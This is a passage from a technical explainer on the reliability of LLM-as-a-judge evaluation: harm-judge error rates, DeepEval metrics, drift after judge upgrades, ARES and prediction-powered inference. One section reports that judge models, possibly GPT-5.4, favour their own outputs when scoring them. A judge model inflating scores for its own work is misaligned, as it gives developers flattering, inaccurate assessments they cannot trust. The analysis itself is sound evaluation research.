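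The last row uses the first of two annotators as the standard. Its counts are the ones that fit the study's published agreement, kappa and totals.

Raw agreement is above 90% in all three studies, but the judges err in different directions. GPT-4o mini rarely flagged a harmless response but missed about one harmful response in eight. The judge in *SARSteer* missed almost no harmful responses but flagged one harmless response in seven, often because the topic sounded dangerous. A team that knew only the agreement rate could not tell whether its harm score was too high or too low.

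People also disagree about what is harmful. In the Gemini study, one annotator marked 161 responses as harmful and the other marked 103. They agreed with each other on 92.6% of the responses, as often as the judge model agreed with the second annotator. Measured against the second annotator, the judge missed 9 of 103 harmful responses and flagged 69 of 947 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 7%. Measured against the first, the false-alarm rate was 3%.

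The miss rates also depend on how researchers sample the responses. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* sampled 100 responses that the judge had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. People found that 99 of the first group and 13 of the second were harmful. If the judge flagged only 10% of a system's responses and these proportions stayed the same, then in every 1,000 responses it would catch 99 harmful ones and miss 117, a miss rate of 54% instead of the 12% in the table.

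*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 judge models on 2,123 conversations that users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit. The models had to assign each conversation to one of eight kinds of harm or to "no harm", and their accuracy ranged from 26% for Llama 3 8B to 86% for GPT-4o. Most models tended to flag harmless conversations as unsafe, and even the stronger ones had trouble with this.

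Ren and colleagues kept only conversations that at least four of six smaller models had flagged. This probably made false alarms more common, because the harmless conversations that remained were ones that tend to fool language models. The accuracy figures, however, may be too high. A single annotator labelled the conversations and then revised the labels after seeing the models' predictions, which could have moved the labels towards the models' answers.

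### Judges that did little better than chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The study collected 6,642 responses from safety tests of four open models, and people labelled each from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). Labels of 3 and above counted as harmful. The study then tested four published harm judges on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful. Their average accuracy was only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the threshold of one judge, JailJudge, did not help much, and its AUC on responses from one of the four models ranged from 0.48 to 0.64.

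These figures cover only responses that a fifth judge had already flagged, so they do not show how harm judges perform in general. The researchers left out the rest to save labelling time, since most were plain refusals that any judge would recognize. For example, a judge that correctly passes 900 obvious refusals and gets half of 100 difficult responses right is 95% accurate overall but 50% accurate on the difficult ones. The study is therefore compatible with the agreement of more than 90% found elsewhere.

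The result matters despite this selection. People judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses to be harmful, or 22% (the paper gives the correct counts but swaps the percentages). A team that treated every flagged response as harmful would have counted more than four times as many harmful responses as people did. The number of harmful responses the first judge missed is unknown, because nobody labelled the ones it passed.

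Part of the disagreement may come from the definition of harm. The human labels measured whether a model complied with a request, even if its instructions would not have worked. A judge that looks for dangerous content could reasonably pass such a response. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports the opposite error in prompt-based judge models, which tend to overestimate the harm in vague replies that agree to a request but give no useful details.

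### Consistent and wrong

A team without human labels cannot validate a harm judge by its consistency alone, as Dussert (2026) shows in *Who judges the judges?*. She tested four small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, as judges of whether responses complied with European rules, such as those on privacy and transparency. Her test set has 49 prompt-response pairs, each with four yes/no questions and the expected answers.

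Mistral 7B was the most consistent judge but the least accurate. On a separate set of prompts, its written reasons matched its scores 92.7% of the time, but it gave the expected answer to only 51.5% of the questions, about the rate expected from guessing. Its accuracy on each of the five topics was also identical in all three question orders Dussert used. A judge that gave the same answer to every question would produce this pattern.

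The best judge, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, averaged 69.1% accuracy across the three orders. Its accuracy on privacy fell from 77.5% to 52.5% when the same questions came in a different order. Dussert raised overall accuracy to 72.6% by assigning each topic to the model that had done best on it, but she chose the models and measured the improvement on the same 49 pairs, so the gain may not hold on new pairs. The exact percentages are also uncertain because each topic has at most ten pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 30 points, and because experts have not yet checked the expected answers.

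Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are accurate either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges were nearly unanimous on some kinds of request and still disagreed with the human labels.

More elaborate reliability statistics have the same limitation. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined KR-20, which measures how strongly the yes/no items of a test go together. For K items with an average correlation of r between them, a standardized version is

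KR = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

The KR-20 formula doesn't use the correct verdicts, so it can't measure how often a judge is right. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten facts, with the correct verdicts known in advance. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the same rate of judge errors, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

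Because Zhu had the correct verdicts, he could measure the error rates a developer needs to know. The judge was wrong on 4.7% of the facts overall, but it accepted 10.4% of the missing facts and rejected only 0.1% of those present. He recommends reporting these two error rates separately, which would also have revealed the opposite errors of the harm judges in the table.

### DeepEval's bias and toxicity scores

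DeepEval measures harm by counting opinions. In the version documented in 2025, a judge model extracts the opinions from an output and decides whether each one is biased or toxic. The scores are

bias = B / N

toxicity = T / N

where N is the number of opinions, B the number of biased ones and T the number of toxic ones. Lower was better, and an output passed by default if its score was at most 0.5. DeepEval has since reversed the direction of some metrics, so a developer should check which way a given version counts.

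Dividing by the number of opinions lets harmless opinions offset harmful ones. An output that consists of one insult scores 1.0 and fails. If the same insult appears among 19 harmless opinions, the output scores 0.05 and passes, although the person insulted may see little difference. Bedrock's yes/no harmfulness metric should flag both outputs, and DeepEval's strict mode, which fails any output containing a toxic opinion, would fail both.

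The formulas also miss harm that is not expressed as an opinion. Dangerous instructions or someone's home address can be entirely factual, so the judge model may find no opinion to count. DeepEval's toxicity score and Perspective's both range from 0 to 1, but they measure different things. A score of 0.5 from DeepEval means that the judge model labeled half the opinions toxic, whereas Perspective's 0.5 estimates that half of readers would find the text toxic.

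None of the human-labelled tests in this section used DeepEval's two metrics or Bedrock's harmfulness prompt, so the error rates from those tests may not apply to these tools. A developer can measure either tool's error rates on a set of labelled outputs, but a small set leaves a lot of uncertainty. A metric that flags all of 100 harmful outputs could still miss up to about 3% of harmful outputs in general.

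## What happens to a score when the judge model changes

Error rates measured on labelled outputs hold only for the judge setup that was tested, which includes the model, the prompt, the verdict scale, and the version of the library that turns verdicts into a number. Changing any of these can change the score of an identical answer, even if the metric keeps its name.

The default judge for DeepEval's faithfulness metric, for example, has changed. An older page of DeepEval's documentation lists gpt-4-0125-preview, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024. By October 2026, the documentation listed gpt-5.4. The metric's name, its rule that a claim passes unless it contradicts the context, and its default threshold of 0.5 all stayed the same. A developer who never chose a judge and plots her scores from 2024 to 2026 as one line is comparing scores from two different judges.

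According to the DeepEval changelog (2026), a June release corrected the formula for contextual precision, which had not matched the documentation. An August release reworded several prompts, with a note that "borderline verdicts may shift slightly". In November, DeepEval changed the default judge for its versions of the Ragas metrics from gpt-3.5-turbo to the library's general default, because OpenAI is retiring gpt-3.5-turbo. The original WikiEval test of Ragas used gpt-3.5-turbo, so its results are little evidence of how these metrics perform with their new judge.

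Developers can avoid silent changes to a library's default judge model by naming the judge in their code. This works only while the provider keeps offering that model unchanged. An open-weight judge that runs on the developer's own machines doesn't depend on a provider in this way.

### Five changes of judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares the scores that old and new judge models gave the same research proposals using the same prompt. The proposals came from submissions to machine-learning conferences. A fixed set of 48 included 12 with known flaws and 12 without, and a separate pool held up to 300 more.

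In the table, changes in the average score are in standard deviations, and a plus sign means the new judge is more lenient. Rank agreement is Kendall's tau on the larger pool.

| Change of judge | Average, 48 fixed proposals | Average, larger pool | Rank agreement, old with new | Rank agreement, same judge twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.31 | +0.33 | 0.61 | 0.68–0.70 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.30 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70–0.82 |
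| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.65 | +0.45 | 0.18 | 0.34–0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | −0.45 | −0.73 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro | +0.42 | not measured | not measured | not measured |

Three of the five newer judges were more lenient, though developers often expect newer judges to be stricter. Gemma's shift on the larger pool was too small to distinguish from zero. The GPT result matters most for DeepEval's users because GPT-5.4 is its current default. With a pass mark of 6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave different pass/fail results on 33% of the 220 proposals in the pool but only 12.5% of the 48 fixed proposals, so a small test set can understate the effect of switching judges.

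Some of the change in scores between judge versions is ordinary noise. The set of proposals in the top 30% changed by 27% between the two GPT versions, but it also changed by 18% when GPT-5.5 graded the same pool twice. A team that compares two versions without repeating either one will attribute all of the change to the new version, including the noise.

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score s for an item with the formula

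s = g(w · z + b)

where z is a list of the judge's assessments of the item, such as its soundness and evidence, w is the weight each assessment gets, b is a constant, and g converts the sum into a score. A new version can change b, which makes the judge stricter or more lenient about everything. It can change w, which puts items in a different order. It can also flatten g, so that most items get nearly the same score. The table shows invented examples of each, with a threshold of 0.7:

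| Answer | Old judge | Stricter judge | Reordering judge | Flattened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Answers that pass | A, B | A | B, C | all |

A developer can correct for the stricter judge by lowering the threshold to 0.5. No threshold restores the old decisions with the reordering judge, even though its average is unchanged, and the flattened judge is useless for this task.

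Changing the Gemma version did cause reordering. The new version scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old one did, and strong proposals 0.43 higher. The new version may well be a better judge, because its scores correlated with human reviewers' soundness scores more strongly than those of any of the other five open models (Spearman 0.59, against 0.29 to 0.35). But switching to a better judge can still make old and new scores impossible to compare.

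### Mistral's collapsed scale

The Mistral upgrade made the scores less varied. On the 48 fixed proposals, the share that received the most common score rose from 42% to 90%, and the standard deviation fell from 0.94 to 0.31. In the pool of 300, 93% of scores had the same value. Someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that the new version was more lenient.

The explanations didn't reveal the problem either, because the new version still wrote a different justification for each proposal. The fault was in how it turned its assessments into scores. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects instead of giving a score, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the clean ones, which the old version had failed to do.

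The prompt was part of the cause. Paraphrasing it raised the standard deviation of the new version's scores to 0.53 and lowered the share of the most common score to 65%, but barely changed the old version's standard deviation (0.94 to 0.87). The new version's scores also did not collapse when it graded computer code. Results from testing the model with one prompt on one kind of text may therefore not apply to other prompts or kinds of text.

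One of the paper's headline figures, that 59% of the top 30% of proposals changed with the Mistral upgrade, overstates the effect. The new version tied 86% of pairs, so the choice of the top 30% depended mostly on the rule for breaking ties, and figures in an appendix imply a change of 34%. The old version was also inconsistent, and 38% of its top 30% changed when it graded the pool a second time.

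All of this concerns overall grades for research proposals. In Ragas and DeepEval, the judge gives a verdict on each claim, which might make a collapse less likely. If a collapse did happen, the judge would accept nearly every claim and most answers would score 1.0, which a developer could mistake for evidence of a very good system.

Zhang and Yang recommend grading a few dozen examples of known quality with both the old and new judge before switching, which takes about 200 calls. They advise against using the new judge if more than half of its scores have the same value. They chose their cutoffs after seeing some of the data, but the rule then gave sensible diagnoses for the GPT and DeepSeek pairs.

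If the scores have shifted only in level, converting old scores to new ones helps. For the GPT pair, a conversion fitted on the 48 fixed proposals cut disagreement about passing from 33% to 19%.

### The same judge after a change of retriever

Verdicts can also change when the judge stays the same. Akarsu and Özdemir (2026), in *Universal Pathologies, Conditional Consequences*, ran five RAG pipelines on 1,132 requirements for aerospace systems, first with one embedding model for retrieval and then with another. GPT-5.4 judged whether the answers were faithful for the same 300 combinations of question, pipeline and repetition under each embedding model, and 41% of its verdicts differed (kappa 0.14).

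Akarsu and Özdemir call the judge fragile and state that it read the same pipeline output both times, but their description of the method contradicts this. They reran the pipelines with each embedding model and gave the judge the retrieved passages, so both the passages and the answer probably differed in many cases. If the new retriever misses the shop's return policy, the answer "You have 30 days" is no longer supported, and even a perfect judge would change its verdict. The 41% mixes such correct changes with errors, and the study has no human labels to separate them.

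Its comparison of two judges is better evidence of unreliability. GPT-4.1 judged the same material and changed only 26% of its verdicts. So on at least 15% of the items, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict and GPT-4.1 did not, which means that one of the judges must have been wrong at least once on each of those items. Kappa between the two judges was 0.30 with the first embedding model and 0.17 with the second, although both judges read identical text.

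A developer can estimate how much of a score change after switching retrievers is noise by saving the answers and passages from one run and having the judge score them twice. Since the text is identical, any verdict that changes shows that the judge is inconsistent. The share of verdicts that change can serve as a baseline for comparison.

### How much the prompt matters

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts on a task where a program can calculate the correct score. Language models planned sequences of calls to software tools, and a program compared each plan with a known correct one on the choice of tools, their parameters, their order, and whether the plan covered the whole request. Judges scored the same four points as 0, 0.5 or 1. Alignment is 100% minus the average gap between the judge's scores and the program's.

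When Qwen3 32B judged plans by Llama 3.3 70B, alignment was 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points higher with a prompt that had a separate scoring guide for each point than with a free-form prompt. With a different judge and a weaker planning model, the gain was 3.9 points on easy tasks, but the free-form prompt was 0.8 points better on hard tasks. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, moved alignment by at most 0.6 points, and having the judge reason step by step before answering moved it by at most 0.3.

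The default score in the prompt also affected the results. The standard prompt for judging without a reference set it to 1.0. Lowering it to 0.5 raised alignment on hard tasks by 0.4 points for plans by Llama 3.3 70B, but by 5.6 points for plans by SmolLM3 3B, the weakest model. With the default at 1.0, judges had given the weakest model credit for incorrect plans. The wording of a prompt can therefore shrink the apparent gap between a good system and a bad one, as well as raise or lower both scores.

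Adding the correct plan to the prompt improved some judges and made others worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro's alignment on medium tasks fell from 92.1% to 86.4% when the prompt included the correct plan. Alignment was also 86.4% when Verma and colleagues instead supplied the correct plan for a different task. The presence of a plan seems to have affected Gemini more than what the plan contained.

### Two conditions for a valid judge

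A judge that gives steady verdicts may simply be failing to notice what matters. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore set two conditions. A verdict should stay the same after an edit that leaves the construct unchanged, and it should change after an edit that alters the construct enough to change the correct verdict. They define

S = P(J(x) = J(Tx)) for irrelevant edits T

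R = P(J(x) ≠ J(Tx)) for relevant edits T

where J(x) is the verdict on a text x, and Tx is the text after the edit. S is the probability that the verdict stays put when it should, and R the probability that it moves when it should. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both are useless, and both average 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report the two numbers separately.

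The construct was overclaiming, or making a scientific claim that goes further than its evidence. Some relevant edits widened a claim, for instance from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more certain, for instance by changing "may improve" to "improves". Irrelevant edits changed formatting, tone or word order. Three people labelled 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence was the original. The test included the 246 relevant and 96 irrelevant edits for which most labellers agreed with the intended effect.

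Across seven judges, S averaged 0.945 and R only 0.319, meaning that the judges changed their verdicts after about 5% of irrelevant edits and 32% of relevant ones. S is high partly by design, because the judges gave grades and the researchers set each judge's cutoff so that its verdict survived at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. This makes the judges comparable, but a looser cutoff would have raised R and lowered S. The finding is therefore that R was low at this level of S.

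R ranged from 0.09 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.56 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The judges detected widened claims more often (0.38) than claims that had become more certain (0.26), and this held for all seven. They detected deleted hedges such as "may" least often (0.21). Similarly, the judges in Cruz Blandón and colleagues' study often missed sentences that made a source sound more certain.

The numbers apply to overclaiming in scientific text, and a judge could be much better at detecting a wrong date or price. Even for overclaiming, R may be too low, because a judge can detect a change that is too small to alter its grade. S may be too high, because the test left out edits that only add length, which is one of the best-known influences on judges. The annotators could not agree on whether those edits change a claim.

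The paper's abstract also reports that instructions to be accurate affect the two kinds of overclaiming in opposite ways, but the body states that the experiment to test this has not been run.

Choosing a new judge by its score on a public benchmark can also mislead developers, because a judge can gain points by favoring surface features without getting better at what the developers need. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, and tested them on pairs of responses from four public datasets. The predictors picked the preferred response in 55% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter response is correct 59.7% of the time.

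A developer can easily build a small version of the two-condition test for a faithfulness metric. The developer takes 50 answers that people have checked and makes two new versions of each, one reworded without changing its meaning and one with a false claim added. Scoring all three versions with the old and new judges shows whether the new judge's scores change less after rewording, drop more when a false claim is added, or merely differ from the old judge's.

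### Judges that score their own work

Changing the judge can also change which system has an advantage, because models may favour their own output. Mohammadi's pilot raised this possibility for Claude Haiku, and Verma and colleagues found a possible case with GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 judged the order of tool calls in its own plans, its bias was +0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most +0.008 for plans by other models. They found no unusual bias on the other three points and can't establish the cause, so this is weak evidence of a general preference. The possibility still matters for DeepEval's users, because GPT-5.4 grades products that run on GPT-5.4 unless the developer picks another judge.

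The problem is worse when a system uses a judge to choose its output and the same judge then scores the result. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source version of a Microsoft Bing method in which a language model grades how relevant a passage is to a query. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 19 teams submitted 77 sets of ranked passages to the 2024 RAG track at TREC, and that UMBRELA graded passages more leniently than the track's human assessors.

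In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), Clarke and Dietz simulated what would have happened if every team had re-ranked its results with UMBRELA, as they had in their own submission. Re-ranking consistently improved the systems according to the human assessors' judgments, so UMBRELA was a useful component. But when UMBRELA also scored the re-ranked systems, Kendall's tau between its ranking of systems and the human one fell to 0.63. If there are no ties, the two rankings disagree about which system is better in about 18% of pairs. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) repeats the demonstration on data from the same track and also concludes that such an evaluation is invalid.

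This happens because the system and the evaluation share the same mistakes. If UMBRELA wrongly gives a top grade to a passage about warranties when the question is about returns, an ordinary system might still rank that passage tenth, where it hardly affects the score. A system that sorts by UMBRELA's grades puts the passage first and gets full credit for it. As a system follows the judge more closely, the judge's scores become less useful for finding the system's remaining errors.

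Thomas and colleagues accept that reusing a judge in this way makes it possible to cheat an evaluation, but they reject a ban on judge models as a "false solution". They also object to the common argument that such judges rank systems differently from humans. A difference alone doesn't show whether the model or the humans are wrong, so researchers need to compare both with gold judgments. In an earlier study at Bing, a language model agreed with such judgments more often than hired assessors did.

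This objection applies to the TREC data, where the human assessors picked topics that interested them from a list of 301 and so were probably not the people who had needed the answers. A tau of 0.63 therefore does not prove that UMBRELA ranked the systems wrongly and the assessors correctly.

The objection does not make a circular evaluation valid, though. Even if UMBRELA made fewer mistakes than the assessors, a system that ranks results by UMBRELA's grades would get credit for each mistake UMBRELA still made, whereas the assessors' mistakes have no such link to the system.

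Scoring with a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. It may not, since the harm judges agreed with each other but not with people. Human labels on a random sample of the system's final answers are a safer check, because the system did not use those labels to choose its answers.

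## ARES: correcting automatic scores with human labels

A team can use a random sample of human labels to estimate how often a judge model is right and how far its average score is off. They can then correct the average and give it a margin of error. *ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Khattab and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to RAG evaluation. It trains small judge models for one document collection and corrects their scores with a few hundred human labels.

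### Training judges on invented questions

ARES needs passages from the collection, at least five example questions with answers, and about 150 or more human-labelled examples. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, FLAN-T5 XXL, writes questions and answers from the passages. ARES discards a question if searching for it doesn't return its own passage first.
2. ARES creates bad examples by pairing questions with the wrong passages and answers. Some are random. Others are harder, such as another passage from the same document or an answer written to contradict the passage.
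3. Three small models learn from these examples to give yes/no verdicts, one each for context relevance, answer faithfulness and answer relevance.
4. The three judges score each RAG system's output, and the human labels correct the averages.

Like the Ragas rule, the faithfulness judge is meant to reject anything that goes beyond the passage. But its negative training examples are answers that either belong to other passages or contradict the right one. The headphones answer gets the 30 days right and then adds free postage. It resembles neither kind of example, so the judge may not have learned to catch it.

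### The comparison with Ragas in 2023

To test rankings, Saad-Falcon and colleagues built nine mock systems from each of six public datasets. They mixed good and bad examples so that the share of good ones rose from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. The table shows how well each method recovered the order of the nine systems, measured by Kendall's tau and averaged over the six datasets.

| Method | Context relevance | Answer relevance |
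|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge, corrected with 300 labels | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| ARES judges, uncorrected | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| ARES judges, corrected with 300 labels | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Human labels only (1,350) | 0.81 | 0.86 |

ARES did best, but the margins are small. Nine systems form 36 pairs, and the correction put at most one more pair in the right order on any dataset. ARES also had 300 labels and training on the documents, while Ragas had neither. The comparison used Ragas 0.0.18 with GPT-3.5, so it is weak evidence about current versions.

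ARES was correct in 83% of its individual judgments of context relevance, compared with 23% for Ragas. However, calling every passage relevant would have been correct about 80% of the time on such data. Ragas scores context relevance as a proportion, and converting that score to a yes or no probably explains much of its low accuracy.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ranked ten real RAG systems on three datasets. Kendall's tau was 0.82 to 1.0 for ARES and 0.73 to 0.87 for Ragas. In this test, an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer, so the standard was text matching rather than human judgment.

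None of these comparisons covered faithfulness, because the datasets had no human-labelled hallucinations. The researchers tested that separately, using ARES alone on two sets of real answers with 200 labels for each. ARES estimated that 47.8% of the first set and 83.5% of the second were faithful, and the true figures were 45.8% and 85.9%. The researchers conclude that ARES reliably distinguishes faithful from hallucinated answers, but its judge classified only 62.5% of the first set correctly. It classified 84.0% of the second set correctly, while calling every answer faithful would have scored 85.9%. The estimates of the overall rates are also unremarkable, since 200 random labels alone would typically miss the true rate by 2 to 4 points.

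### Prediction-powered inference

ARES corrects its averages with prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Let Y be the score people give an answer and f the judge's score for the same answer. Then

mean of Y = mean of f + mean of (Y − f)

The first term on the right uses only automatic scores, so a team can estimate it from thousands of answers. The second term requires both automatic and human scores, so the team estimates it from a small random sample.

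Suppose a judge scores 5,000 of the shop assistant's answers and averages 0.90. On 200 more answers, drawn at random from the same traffic, the judge averages 0.89 and people average 0.82. The corrected mean is

0.90 + (0.82 − 0.89) = 0.83

The variance of the corrected score is Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n, where N is the number of judged answers and n the number of labelled ones. Suppose each verdict is pass or fail, and on the 200 labelled answers the judge passed 17 that people failed and failed 3 that people passed. Then Var(Y − f) is 20/200 − 0.07² = 0.095, and Var(f) is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The standard error is √(0.09/5,000 + 0.095/200) = 0.022.

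| Estimate | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.90 | 0.89–0.91 |
| 200 labels alone | 0.82 | 0.77–0.87 |
| Judge corrected by PPI | 0.83 | 0.79–0.87 |

The interval from the judge's scores alone is by far the narrowest, and it excludes the corrected rate. Nearly all the uncertainty in the PPI estimate comes from the 200 labels, so judging another 50,000 answers would hardly reduce it. The same formula works for graded scores such as Ragas faithfulness, provided people score answers on the same scale.

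A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ:

corrected mean = people's mean + λ × (judge's mean on all answers − judge's mean on the labelled ones)

This is the simple version when λ = 1, and it ignores the judge when λ = 0. PPI++ picks the weight that minimizes the variance, so a useless judge barely worsens the estimate. In the example, that weight is about 0.74. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites eight studies since 2024 that apply such methods to AI evaluation. It extends them to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

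PPI corrects the average but leaves individual verdicts unchanged. In the example, the judge passed nearly half of the bad answers, so roughly 400 of the 4,500 answers it passed are bad, and the correction doesn't identify them. In an extreme case from ARES, a judge trained on one dataset and tested on another got only 28.4% of its answer-relevance verdicts right, yet its corrected scores ranked the nine mock systems with a tau of 0.89. That can happen if a judge rejects most good answers but rejects bad ones even more often, because its pass rate still rises with the true share of good answers.

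### Correcting with error rates

An older method from medical screening uses the judge's error rates. If θ is the true pass rate, a judge reports on average

p = θ × specificity + (1 − θ) × (1 − sensitivity)

Suppose the judge passes 98% of good answers (specificity 0.98) and half of the bad ones (sensitivity 0.50). With a true rate of 83%, it reports 0.83 × 0.98 + 0.17 × 0.5, or 90%. Solving for θ gives the correction:

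θ = (p + sensitivity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.90 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.48 = 0.83

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this estimate and gives an interval for it. With the 200 labels from the example, the interval is about 0.76 to 0.90. This is wider than the interval from the labels alone, because sensitivity is estimated from only 36 bad answers and dividing by 0.48 roughly doubles any error.

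Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies. None of the seven judges they tried gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. Such votes are hard to predict. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 68% of chatbot comparisons. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to help.

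Unlike PPI, the error-rate formula does not require the labelled answers to have the same pass rate as the new ones. It requires only that the judge's two error rates stay the same. Suppose the team reuses an old labelled set in which people pass 50% of the answers and the judge passes 74%. PPI would subtract 24 points from 0.90 and report 0.66, while the error-rate formula would still give 0.83.

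### When the judge is harder on one system

That requirement can fail when a team compares systems. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the raw verdicts. After both models' scores were corrected with one shared set of error rates, Gemma was 33.0 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49.

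The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, with an estimated lead of 14.9 points, but the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 still did not contain the true difference.

ARES used the same 300 labels for all nine mock systems. In the simplest form of PPI, a shared labelled set adds the same amount to every system's score, so it can't change their order. The small gains in ranking must therefore come from some other detail of the procedure.

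High agreement with people doesn't rule out this kind of bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) used 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters' scores hardly differed between topics. The average score of six judge models had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the raters, which many papers would accept as validation. Yet the judges' scores differed significantly between topics on a standard test (p = 0.0002). The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06. After PPI with 30 labelled essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

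In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small constant bias becomes statistically significant when a judge has little random error. He therefore wants authors to correct judge scores however high the agreement is. He also wants them to report the judge's exact version and prompt, how they sampled the labelled items, and which correction they used. Fiedler also asks for the judge's error rates on each system.

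With either method, a team that changes its judge can reuse its labelled answers by running the new judge on them. If the team changes its RAG system, PPI requires labels for the new system's answers. The error-rate method can reuse the old labels only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new answers, and checking this also requires some new labels.

### How many labels

Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per system and sets a hard minimum of 15. That is enough to keep his corrected tests at their stated error rates, but not for a precise estimate. With 30 labels, the margin in the shop example would be ±0.11, too wide to distinguish 0.83 from 0.90. ARES needed more labels to separate systems 2.5 points apart. On one dataset, its tau for context relevance was 0.44 with 100 labels, 0.72 with 150 and 1.0 with 400.

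The value of a judge depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and people's. With PPI++, n labels are worth

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

labels without a judge. In the shop example ρ² is about 0.39, so 200 labels do the work of about 320. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if it is below 0.2. The correlation of 0.83 between Ragas faithfulness and one expert in the October study gives a ρ² of 0.69, which would make each label worth up to three. DeepEval's correlation of 0.395 on news summaries gives 0.16, too low to be worth the trouble.

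Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works backwards from the precision a team wants to the number of human labels it needs. If the team would need n* labels without a judge, it still needs at least n*(1 − ρ²) with one, however many answers the judge scores. To estimate the shop's pass rate to within 3 points, the team would need about 600 labels without a judge and 385 with one that has scored 5,000 answers. Even if the judge scored more, the team would need at least about 365. The team can also save effort by labelling more answers of the types the judge predicts badly, but by at most 13% in Kim's examples.

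These label counts are meant for estimating an average and are too small for measuring sensitivity to rare faults. If only 1% of answers are bad, 200 randomly chosen answers will include about two bad ones.

Replacing the human labels with a stronger model's is risky. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 500 labels from GPT-4, tau fell in five of six comparisons. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used a panel of language models to look for faulty items in a grammar benchmark. The panel agreed with the human majority more often than a single person did (95% of items versus 87%), but it found fewer of the faulty items (11% versus 47%).

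### Raters who disagree for good reasons

PPI treats human labels as correct, although some answers have no single correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) distinguishes careless mistakes from cases where more than one rating is reasonable. When raters have to choose one option, a person and an LLM judge may choose differently even if both would rate the same options as reasonable.

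Suppose 10% of the shop assistant's answers slightly overstate the return policy, so a rater could reasonably pass or fail them. The corrected rate is 0.83 if the raters pass all of these answers, but 0.73 if they fail them all, and 0.73 is well outside the first interval. Each estimate is sound for the standard the raters applied. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters select every option they find reasonable, which would reveal these borderline answers.

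They tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge that looked best under the usual validation performed 34% worse than the one their approach selected. The 34% figure comes from a single dataset and depends on their standard for the comparison. Arawjo notes that PPI tolerates random disagreement, which averaging several raters reduces, but "cannot manufacture agreement where none exists".

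Even unanimous raters will accept an answer based on an outdated return policy if they see only the retrieved passages. PPI then accurately estimates how often people accept answers rather than how often the answers are right.

### Fitting several metrics to human scores

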